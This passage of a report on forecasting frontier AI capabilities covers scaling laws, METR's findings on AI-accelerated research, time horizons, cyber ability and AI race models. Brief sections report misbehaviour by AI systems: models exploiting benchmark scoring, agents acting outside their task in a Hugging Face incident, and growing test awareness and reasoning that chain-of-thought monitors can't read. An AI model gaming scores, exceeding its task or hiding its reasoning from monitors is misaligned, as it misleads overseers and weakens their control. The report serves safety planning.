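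ln(−ln(success rate)) = 2.290 − 0.342 × x

For the fifth model x is 4, which gives 0.924. Reversing the logarithms gives e^0.924 = 2.52, then e^(−2.52), a success rate of 8.0%.

For the error range, the developer uses the standard formula for predicting a new point from a fitted line:

forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

The typical distance of the points from the line, s, is 0.0226. With n = 4 points, t is 2.92 for a 90% range. The new point x* is 4, and the average x̄ is 1.5. The result is 0.924 ± 0.104, which corresponds to a success rate between 6.1% and 10.3%. Because this range includes 10%, a developer that considers 10% dangerous should have the safeguards ready, even though the central forecast is lower. Under the central forecast, someone who makes ten attempts at misuse has about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

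The developer should also check whether the method would have predicted the fourth model's score from the first three. A line through those three predicts 2.6%, and the fourth model scored 3%. The error is small, but underestimating the ability is the more dangerous mistake, and the error could be an early sign that the line is bending upward. If a faster mechanism took over and the slope doubled after the fourth model, the fifth would succeed about 17% of the time. The calculated range excludes this possibility because it assumes that the line stays straight.

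### Why task forecasts often fail

Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces this difficulty to how testers compute the scores. A tester takes the log-probability of the correct answer, converts it to a probability, divides that by the total probability of all the options, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability. The researchers measured how closely each of these quantities followed training computation on each question, across five model families and 12 benchmarks.

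On one science benchmark, the correlation between computation and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options reduced that share to 40%, and measuring accuracy instead reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The correlations weaken because the wrong options' probabilities change too, as Wei and colleagues had noticed. Suppose that three successive models give the right option probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, and the strongest wrong option 0.005, 0.2 and 0.1. The right option's probability rises steadily, but the first and third models answer correctly and the second doesn't. Using the Brier score, a smoother measure than accuracy, barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the wrong options' probabilities as well.

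Scores on other kinds of test can be unpredictable too. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had studied and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the rest, scores variously fell with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

Small changes to a test could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, one group's models had steadily rising scores while another's scores went up and down, although both groups trained on some of the same data. The groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Changing the text used to measure loss could even change which training data looked better for a task.

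For a task that nobody has tried to forecast, 39% is probably a better guide than the successful forecasts of GPT-4 and of Hu's models, which covered tasks that suited the method. But this doesn't mean that 61% of dangerous abilities are unpredictable. The data came from two research projects, and some failures had fixable causes. In one case, the trend was hidden because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A sudden breakthrough also counts as a failure of the simple curve, though researchers might have predicted it with heavy sampling or fine-tuning.

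Forecasting loss from very small models can require an extensive search over training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They could see no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but it became visible with 64 and was accurate with 256. Small models are much more sensitive than large ones to settings such as the learning rate, so a badly tuned model can hide the trend. The search is still practical, because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

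Extrapolating much more than tenfold was still unreliable. When the researchers fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the lowest possible loss. A task forecast can magnify such errors. An error of 0.02 in the loss on each token changes the forecast for a hundred-token answer by a factor of about seven.

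The link between loss and ability also depends on the training data. Lourie and colleagues use this link to compare model designs trained on the same data, and they warn that it doesn't hold when the data changes. Frontier developers often change their data between generations, which makes the old curve of score against loss invalid, but they can fit a new one by training small models on the new data. Neither curve includes the gains from post-training, which need a separate forecast.

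### Choosing a method

| Ability to forecast | Method | How far ahead it has worked | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks that small models occasionally complete, such as short programs | Heavy sampling, then extrapolation from computation or size | 2.6 to 1,000 times the computation | Progress speeds up, or small models never succeed |
| Knowledge and comprehension tests on which small models beat chance | Computation to loss to score | Varies; 18 of 46 tasks followed a predictable curve | Wrong options gain probability, or the training data changes |
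| Tasks on which every small model is at chance, if training examples exist | Fine-tuning small models | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | The task combines many skills |
| Agent tasks that existing models partly complete | Factors from public models | From below GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, given GPT-4's benchmark scores | A new kind of training changes the relationship |
| Abilities with a known internal mechanism | Watching for a precursor | About the last sixth of training before the ability appears | The precursor forms for another reason |

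All five methods require someone to name the ability and write a test for it. None could have predicted that a language model could guess whether defendants would reoffend before Ganguli and colleagues thought to test for it. A forecast of loss or general capability can show that the next model will be stronger, but someone still has to think of the test. If developers keep their small models and old checkpoints, they can run a new test on the whole series at once and see whether the ability was already growing.

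## Which capabilities are expected next

All five forecasting methods start from a named ability, so a planner needs a list of candidates. People who build or evaluate frontier models have published several, most often the ability to do AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist also expects abilities that he can't name.

### A loss of 0.68 to 0.7

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

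The model that began answering long-standing mathematical problems had a loss of about 0.76, so the window is 0.06 to 0.08 lower, roughly the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model in the window would assign a typical hundred-token passage of the test code a probability 400 to 3,000 times higher than the 0.76 model did.

Pachocki bases his forecast on the pattern of earlier steps, which he matched with abilities only afterwards. The forecast is hard to prove wrong, since almost any impressive result in the period it covers would seem to confirm it. OpenAI could make it testable by listing tasks that its current models fail and registering, before the next run, the loss at which it expects each task to become possible.

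A list of expected capabilities would have gaps. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called OpenAI's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones. He also wrote that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. A developer that relies on benchmarks will therefore follow the fastest gains closely but could miss a slower gain in an ability that is harder to score, such as deception.

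### Automated AI research

Most of the forecasts that give dates are about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. The best outside evidence on how far this has gone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where it interviewed staff and had access to internal data on training and unreleased models.

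METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces the main public evidence, which is a set of scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of combined benchmarks. The scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic document, which did not include the newest internal models, put the figure at 1.7. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of those models, which finished training between July and October.

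METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. A planner who watches only for an unusually large training run could therefore miss a year in which capabilities advance as much as they previously did in two. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks a very large part of the acceleration came from compute efficiency, or getting more capability from the same computation.

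The estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell by how much. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

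Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, and even an accurate twelvefold gain for individuals need not make the company much faster. If a share f of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't speed up,

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/12)

With f at 55%, the whole process goes only twice as fast. With f at 90%, it goes 5.7 times as fast.

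Experiments with software developers also give reason to distrust self-reports. METR (2026) found that early-2025 AI made developers take 19% longer on their tasks. In a later round, some of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took 4% less. The true gain may be larger, because the later experiment left out some of the developers and tasks that benefit most.

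OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks on their own. The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

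The table gives the main dated forecasts, as The Indian Express, The Free Press Journal and Mowshowitz report them. The last forecast comes from a separate weekly post by Mowshowitz.

| Forecaster | What they expect | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | By March 2028 | Progress in its own research |
| Jakub Pachocki | A burst of fundamental advances in pretraining | As soon as 2027 | OpenAI's results in mathematics |
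| Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI | Claude leads Anthropic's research, then does nearly all of it | Mid-2027, then plausibly the end of 2027 | Trend in Anthropic's internal data |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* | An intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement | 2027, as his baseline | Revised after METR's report |

These forecasts go well beyond what anyone has observed. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

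Progress would sustain itself only if each round of improvement shortened the next one without more help from people. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and every round doubles the speed of research. If each round's problems are 1.5 times as hard as the last, the second round takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and in theory all the rounds together fit into four years. If each round's problems are three times as hard as the last, the first three rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though AI does the work.

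METR found no strong diminishing returns, and no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Todd's extrapolation also assumes that the last parts of research will be as easy to hand over as the first. The spread in OpenAI's success rates makes that doubtful.

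AI can substantially accelerate research, and so shorten the time available for safety work, long before it automates research completely. METR (2026) objected in May that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked this possibility. If AI doubles the pace of progress, a safeguard that takes three months to build will be ready only after capabilities have advanced as much as they used to in six months.

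### Longer autonomous work

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the time-horizon estimates from METR's May 2026 report, which covered February and March.

| Models | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Best public models | about 12 hours (range 5 to 61) | about 1.5 hours (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |
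| Best internal models, as METR judged | probably 16 hours or more | probably 3 to 4 hours |

METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. It can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. Horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80% give k = 2/3. On that curve, a public model would complete about 31% of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under a minute. An attacker who can try many times may need only the first of these rates, while a company that wants unsupervised work needs something closer to the second.

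*METR time horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of four capability metrics.

If tenfold growth continued, the 50% horizon of public models would reach a working month (about 160 hours) in spring 2027, and the 80% horizon would follow about a year later. At METR's older estimate of 3.3 times a year, the dates would be spring 2028 and early 2030. According to the forum post, growth is likely to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so fast.

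The starting point is uncertain. Even with tenfold annual growth, the range from 5 to 61 hours shifts the date of any milestone by about 13 months. The original suite had few long tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, it combined software steps of 1 to 30 seconds with research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but it reviewed apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring. Excluding that share would reduce a measured success rate of 50% on such tasks to at most 42%.

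Real research seems to be harder for models than these benchmarks. The curve for public models predicts success on 72% of three-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. Their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research was therefore no more than about three hours in October. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but planners shouldn't assume that a model with a 16-hour benchmark horizon can do two days of unsupervised research.

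A newer METR measure, the expenditure horizon, compares the cost of agents with that of people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* cautions that this measure too shows what AI can do alone, but shows very little about how much AI speeds up researchers. Measuring that speedup would require a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI.

### Cyber capability

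Cyber ability has already grown a great deal, and Pachocki expects agents to become able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure. Mowshowitz quotes test results that OpenAI has since published for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers. The model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research harness.

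OpenAI ran this test itself. It sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and is still getting other vulnerabilities fixed, which suggests that many of the flaws were still open to attack. The test can't measure much more improvement, because GPT-6 Cyber already exploited 55% of the vulnerabilities it reproduced and a later model could not double that score on them. Testers will need harder targets, such as well-defended networks, to measure the next large improvement.

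Pachocki sees a narrow window in which defenders can use the best models to secure critical systems. Mowshowitz objects that a single window implies a fixed set of flaws and one leap in the ability to find them. If he is right, developers will need to repeat the defensive work with each new generation of models.

Agents can cause harm without a malicious user. Pachocki acknowledges that in the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task. A tester who checks only whether a model can help a criminal would miss this behavior.

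### Mathematical and scientific discovery

OpenAI has forecast that AI systems will make more significant discoveries from 2028, and they have arguably begun to do so in mathematics. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it, but the company gives priority to automating AI and alignment research. A developer that trained for mathematics may therefore be able to achieve more than OpenAI has so far.

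Pachocki thinks deep learning could see a similar run of discoveries, since researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. The analogy is imperfect because a proof is finished once a mathematician or a program has checked it, whereas a new training method needs experiments, some of them at large scale. Even if a model proposed a hundred good ideas a day, researchers could still wait months for the chips to test them. This limit applies even more to biology and chemistry, where someone has to do the laboratory work.

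Choosing which ideas to test also requires judgement, which shows less sign of progress. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures judgement about AI safety research. According to Mowshowitz, scores with a shortcut removed have fallen over time, in some cases below chance. He suggests that models and test writers may simply disagree about what good research is. Scores below chance do point to systematic disagreement, since a model that only lacked judgement would guess and score near chance.

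### Biological uplift

Biological uplift is help that lets someone do dangerous biological work they otherwise couldn't. Pachocki names engineered pathogens among the risks of technologies that AI might enable, but he gives no date or measurement.

Loss and time horizons are poor guides to how much a model would help a novice in the laboratory. A model can answer every written question about a procedure while a novice following its advice still fails to carry it out, and a small improvement in troubleshooting could matter more than a large one in knowledge. To measure this uplift directly, testers would have to give harmless laboratory tasks to comparable groups of novices, some with access to the model and some without. Such a study takes much longer than a benchmark, so a developer that wants results before release has to recruit and train the staff for it before the model exists.

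### Reasoning that monitors can't read

Some expected abilities would make all the others harder to detect, because a model that recognizes a test can behave differently in it. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing or training them, and he expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less effective.

OpenAI has mainly checked its models' motives by reading their chains of thought, but Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less. As pretraining improves, models become much more capable without written reasoning. They are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning process and manipulating it. This resembles latent planning in couplets on a larger scale, though he describes a general trend and doesn't claim to have found long hidden plans. He hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring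 with monitors trained on a model's internal activations.

### Whether language models lack something essential

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that developers' spending is evidence against an imminent automated researcher. Developers pay for training environments that teach models to browse the web or build financial models in Excel. People don't need a special training phase for every program they might use. Patel reasons that most of this preparation would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do.

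Some researchers reply that such training is only a crude first step towards an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the problem of learning. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. Another reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how much a job depends on knowledge specific to one company or situation.

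Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* identifies the missing ability as sample efficiency, or learning from few examples. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours and learn a new job while doing it. Defenders of language models answer that the models learn quickly from examples in a prompt, even if training takes many. Sample efficiency may cover several distinct abilities, so progress on one doesn't necessarily bring progress on the others.

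METR's findings don't refute these arguments, because the acceleration at Anthropic comes mostly from people working with AI. People can supply the judgement and on-the-job learning that a model lacks. The sceptics could be right that full automation is far off, even if the pace of research doubles. Their case would be much weaker if a model took over a researcher's unfinished project, learned its peculiarities over several weeks and got better at the work without further training by the developer.

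### How earlier forecasts turned out

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of all code within months. By September, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* judged the prediction very wrong. It cited an estimate that AI generated about 40% of code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. Claude made this rough estimate from industry surveys, but both figures are far below 90%.

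OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, by contrast, was too cautious by the company's own account. It forecast "very small discoveries" for 2026, but by November OpenAI was describing answers to long-standing mathematical problems as groundbreaking. OpenAI is judging its own work, and mathematics is only one field.

Some specialists in AI research automation also expected too little acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, forecast that AI would speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. METR's central estimate of the overall acceleration is a factor of about 2. Greenblatt could still be nearly right, because the low end of METR's range is 1.3 and AI caused only part of the acceleration.

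The evidence so far counts against claims from late 2024 that scaling was over. In October 2025, Transformer reported that Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's losses have since improved markedly, which fits a return to scaling, but we can't tell from them how much computation GPT-6 used.

A few cases can't show whether experts' forecasts are generally too bold or too cautious. Amodei's forecast depended on how quickly companies everywhere adopted AI, while the forecasts that proved too low concerned what developers could do with their best models. Forecasts about developers' best models matter more for safety planning, because dangerous abilities appear at the developer first.

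Alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz, who reports this, agrees that 2027 could be dangerous but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much since METR's report. He also warns against treating an uneventful 2027 as a refutation of such forecasts, since someone who gives an event a 30% chance expects it not to happen. He advises preparing both for drastic change in 2027 and for life still being mostly normal in 2029. A developer that follows this advice would have its first safeguards ready for the early dates and would budget to maintain them for several years.

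## Estimating how much time there is before the next large run

Developers can extrapolate from small models to estimate what ten times as much computation might bring, but not when anyone will use that much. Planners also need to know the earliest dates the next large run could start and finish. Chips, money and efficiency limit how early those dates can be. Competition affects how hard a developer tries to meet them, and perhaps how careful it is.

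### How long a run takes

The length of a run depends on the computation it needs and the chips available:

run time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × useful FLOP per chip per second)

If each chip does 10^15 useful operations per second, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, for a run of 10^27 FLOP, the size that OpenAI decided against for GPT-5. The run would take 39 days with three times as many chips, or with the original cluster if engineers found a way to get the same model from a third of the computation.

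Outsiders can sometimes learn from a company's contracts when it will get new chips. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, and disclosed an agreement to rent chips from SpaceXAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic expected to have all of this capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month for it from then on. December is therefore the earliest a training run could use all of it, though Anthropic may use much of it to serve customers. Efficiency gains are harder for outsiders to see because developers usually keep their training methods secret.

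### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability c, which falls at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Each team values its own success at 1 and any disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

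The researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, which means that dropping all precautions is worth half the full range of capability. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. Their choices depend on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Starting from complete safety, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so both teams stay at complete safety and the risk is zero.
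- **Each team knows only its own capability.** In equilibrium each team sets its safety at half its capability, since a weaker team has to gamble more to win. A chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** B can win only if its safety is more than 0.3 below A's. A has to cut its own safety to 0.3, at which point B couldn't get ahead even with no precautions. A wins, with a 70% risk of disaster.

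A could be more careful if the teams were less hostile. When the teams have full information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, A would choose a safety level of 0.6. B could then win only with a safety level below 0.3, and B values a 30% chance of its own success no more than a 60% chance of A's success.

The two capabilities in this example are close together. Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over all possible capabilities, and the table shows the results of their formulas for four cases.

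| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first case, full information raises the risk from zero to 42%. The teams are less than 1 apart three times out of four, and the leader then has to cut corners to stay ahead. The paper's surprising result is that teams who know more about each other can be in more danger.

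But the result compares full information with total ignorance, and AI developers already know a good deal about their own models. For them, the relevant change is from the middle column to the last one, which can raise or lower the risk. In the third case, where capability counts for less and enmity is moderate, publishing everyone's position lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Weak teams gamble when they can't see their rivals, and publishing positions lets a team with a large lead see that it doesn't need to.

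Later models also show effects in both directions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States that learn their rivals' capabilities compete less if they turn out to be far apart, and harder if they turn out to be close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to decide the winner. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a state that is behind waits to use a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable.

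People may behave less patiently than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a game. Their position in the race and what had happened in earlier rounds shaped their choices, but their measured attitude to risk was not a significant predictor. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are weak evidence about companies, but they suggest that a developer that learns it is behind may take more risks even when it bears those risks itself.

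### OpenAI's loss figures as a test case

OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026. It acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but considered the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Microsoft replied almost at once. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, put this "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. He also cautioned that different developers' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

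In the two-team model, news of a small gap is dangerous. However, OpenAI has trained better models than the one Microsoft matched. One of them has a loss of about 0.76, which puts Microsoft 0.06 behind, about three-quarters of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Microsoft could interpret these figures as showing either that it has nearly caught up or that it is still well behind.

The two-team model also leaves out OpenAI's reason for publishing, which was to help developers agree on common limits. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could use agreements to escape a dangerous equilibrium, and note that secrecy makes it harder to build the necessary trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh that supports this point. In that model, two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster,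 and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. A firm that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival is also holding back.

The effect of OpenAI's disclosure depends on whether an agreement follows. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date for one. Until developers agree on a limit, the disclosure could intensify the race without producing the restraint it was supposed to make possible. The added danger is probably small, because rivals could already test every model OpenAI had released. Rivals learned more from the figures for unreleased models, which show how soon OpenAI might pull further ahead.

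A planner at another company can also use the figures to estimate when the next large run will come. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish theirs too, because the trend in each developer's own losses matters most. If a developer's losses started to fall faster, outsiders would have warning that the next step is coming sooner than chip contracts suggest.

### Spending, lags and what a new model earns

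If competition drives scale, we would expect developers to be willing to spend heavily on training before they can afford it, and to be worse off when they fall a few months behind. There is evidence for both predictions.

Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, exceeding its revenue in both years. This spending covers more than training runs, so it doesn't show the size of the largest one. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes internal documents in which OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training. OpenAI didn't expect to bring in more cash than it spends until 2030.

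The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs nearly quadrupled, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the company's firm long-term commitments for chips and servers since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Including contracts that are conditional or that Anthropic can cancel, the total is up to $807 billion.

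A developer that stops improving its models soon loses its lead. Yeni Şafak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. Prices are also falling. Anthropic cut Claude Opus prices by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, more than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so these models would account for at least $13.4 billion. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors in an earlier draft that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. Anthropic also warned them that its safety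 measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

These figures overstate how much Anthropic would lose by waiting. Customers usually move to the newest model when it comes out, so a company that releases often would earn most of its revenue from recent models even if it had no rivals. If a release came three months late, many customers would keep paying for the older model. Companies also have a legal reason to list every possible risk in a prospectus. A better measure would be how much customers' spending shifts when one developer releases a model and its rivals don't.

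Heavy spending could also result from customers wanting more than the companies can supply. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly 14 times that of a year before, and a monopolist growing that fast would also buy chips. A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives one theoretical reason to think that rivalry matters. In it, dividing the same resources among more developers leads them to spend a larger share on speed. Overall, there is good evidence that competition makes developers release models often, but weaker evidence that it makes them train larger ones.

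### Why pressure doesn't always produce a larger run

OpenAI had strong competitors in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that it trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Post-training, especially teaching a model to reason, improved models faster and for much less money than more pretraining would have. A company that needs a better model within a few months will choose post-training over a new pretraining run, which is partly why OpenAI's pretraining losses hardly moved for almost three years. Once these cheap gains become harder to find, competition could push developers back to larger training runs.

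The supply of chips and electricity also limits how soon a run can start, and competition can't change that by much. A blocked construction permit for a data center can delay a run by more than a rival's release can speed it up. Developers also have to book much of their capacity years in advance, before they know how many customers they will have. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists being unable to secure enough computing power among its major risks. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* (International Business Times) reports that the company also told investors that political opposition to data centers has become more organized.

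Training also competes with customer use for chips. In 2025, OpenAI's cost of running its models quadrupled, and The Decoder reports that the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice because demand exceeded its plans. A popular product pays for the next training run, but serving its users can also delay that run by taking up chips.

Money constrains some developers less than others. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it can pay for a large run if it can get the chips. In February, OpenAI expected its spending to exceed its revenue by $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, so it would have to postpone some of its plans if investors became less willing to fund it.

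Contracts can also bring a run forward. Muppidi and Hirsch point out that Anthropic can leave its SpaceX agreement from 2027 with 90 days' notice, while its $110 billion agreement with Amazon lasts until 2036. Anthropic has to pay for capacity under a binding contract whether or not it uses it, so the company has a reason to start training once the chips arrive, even if no rival is close.

Safety concerns have also delayed training. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a powerful model over security concerns.

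### Reaching a new level on the same machine

Efficiency gains weaken the link between competition and scale further, because a developer under pressure can improve its methods instead of buying a larger cluster. They also make the next step harder to date. If the computation a developer uses for its largest run grows by a factor of g each year, and better methods make each operation worth h times as much each year, then

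years until a model worth F times the computation = ln F / (ln g + ln h)

Suppose the computation available for training triples every year. Without better methods, a developer would need 25 months to train a model with ten times the effective computation of its last one. If training efficiency also triples every year, the developer would need less than 13 months. If AI then doubles the pace of efficiency research, so that efficiency grows ninefold each year, the developer would need about eight and a half months. In that last case, a planner who tracked only the growth in chips would expect the model about 17 months too late.

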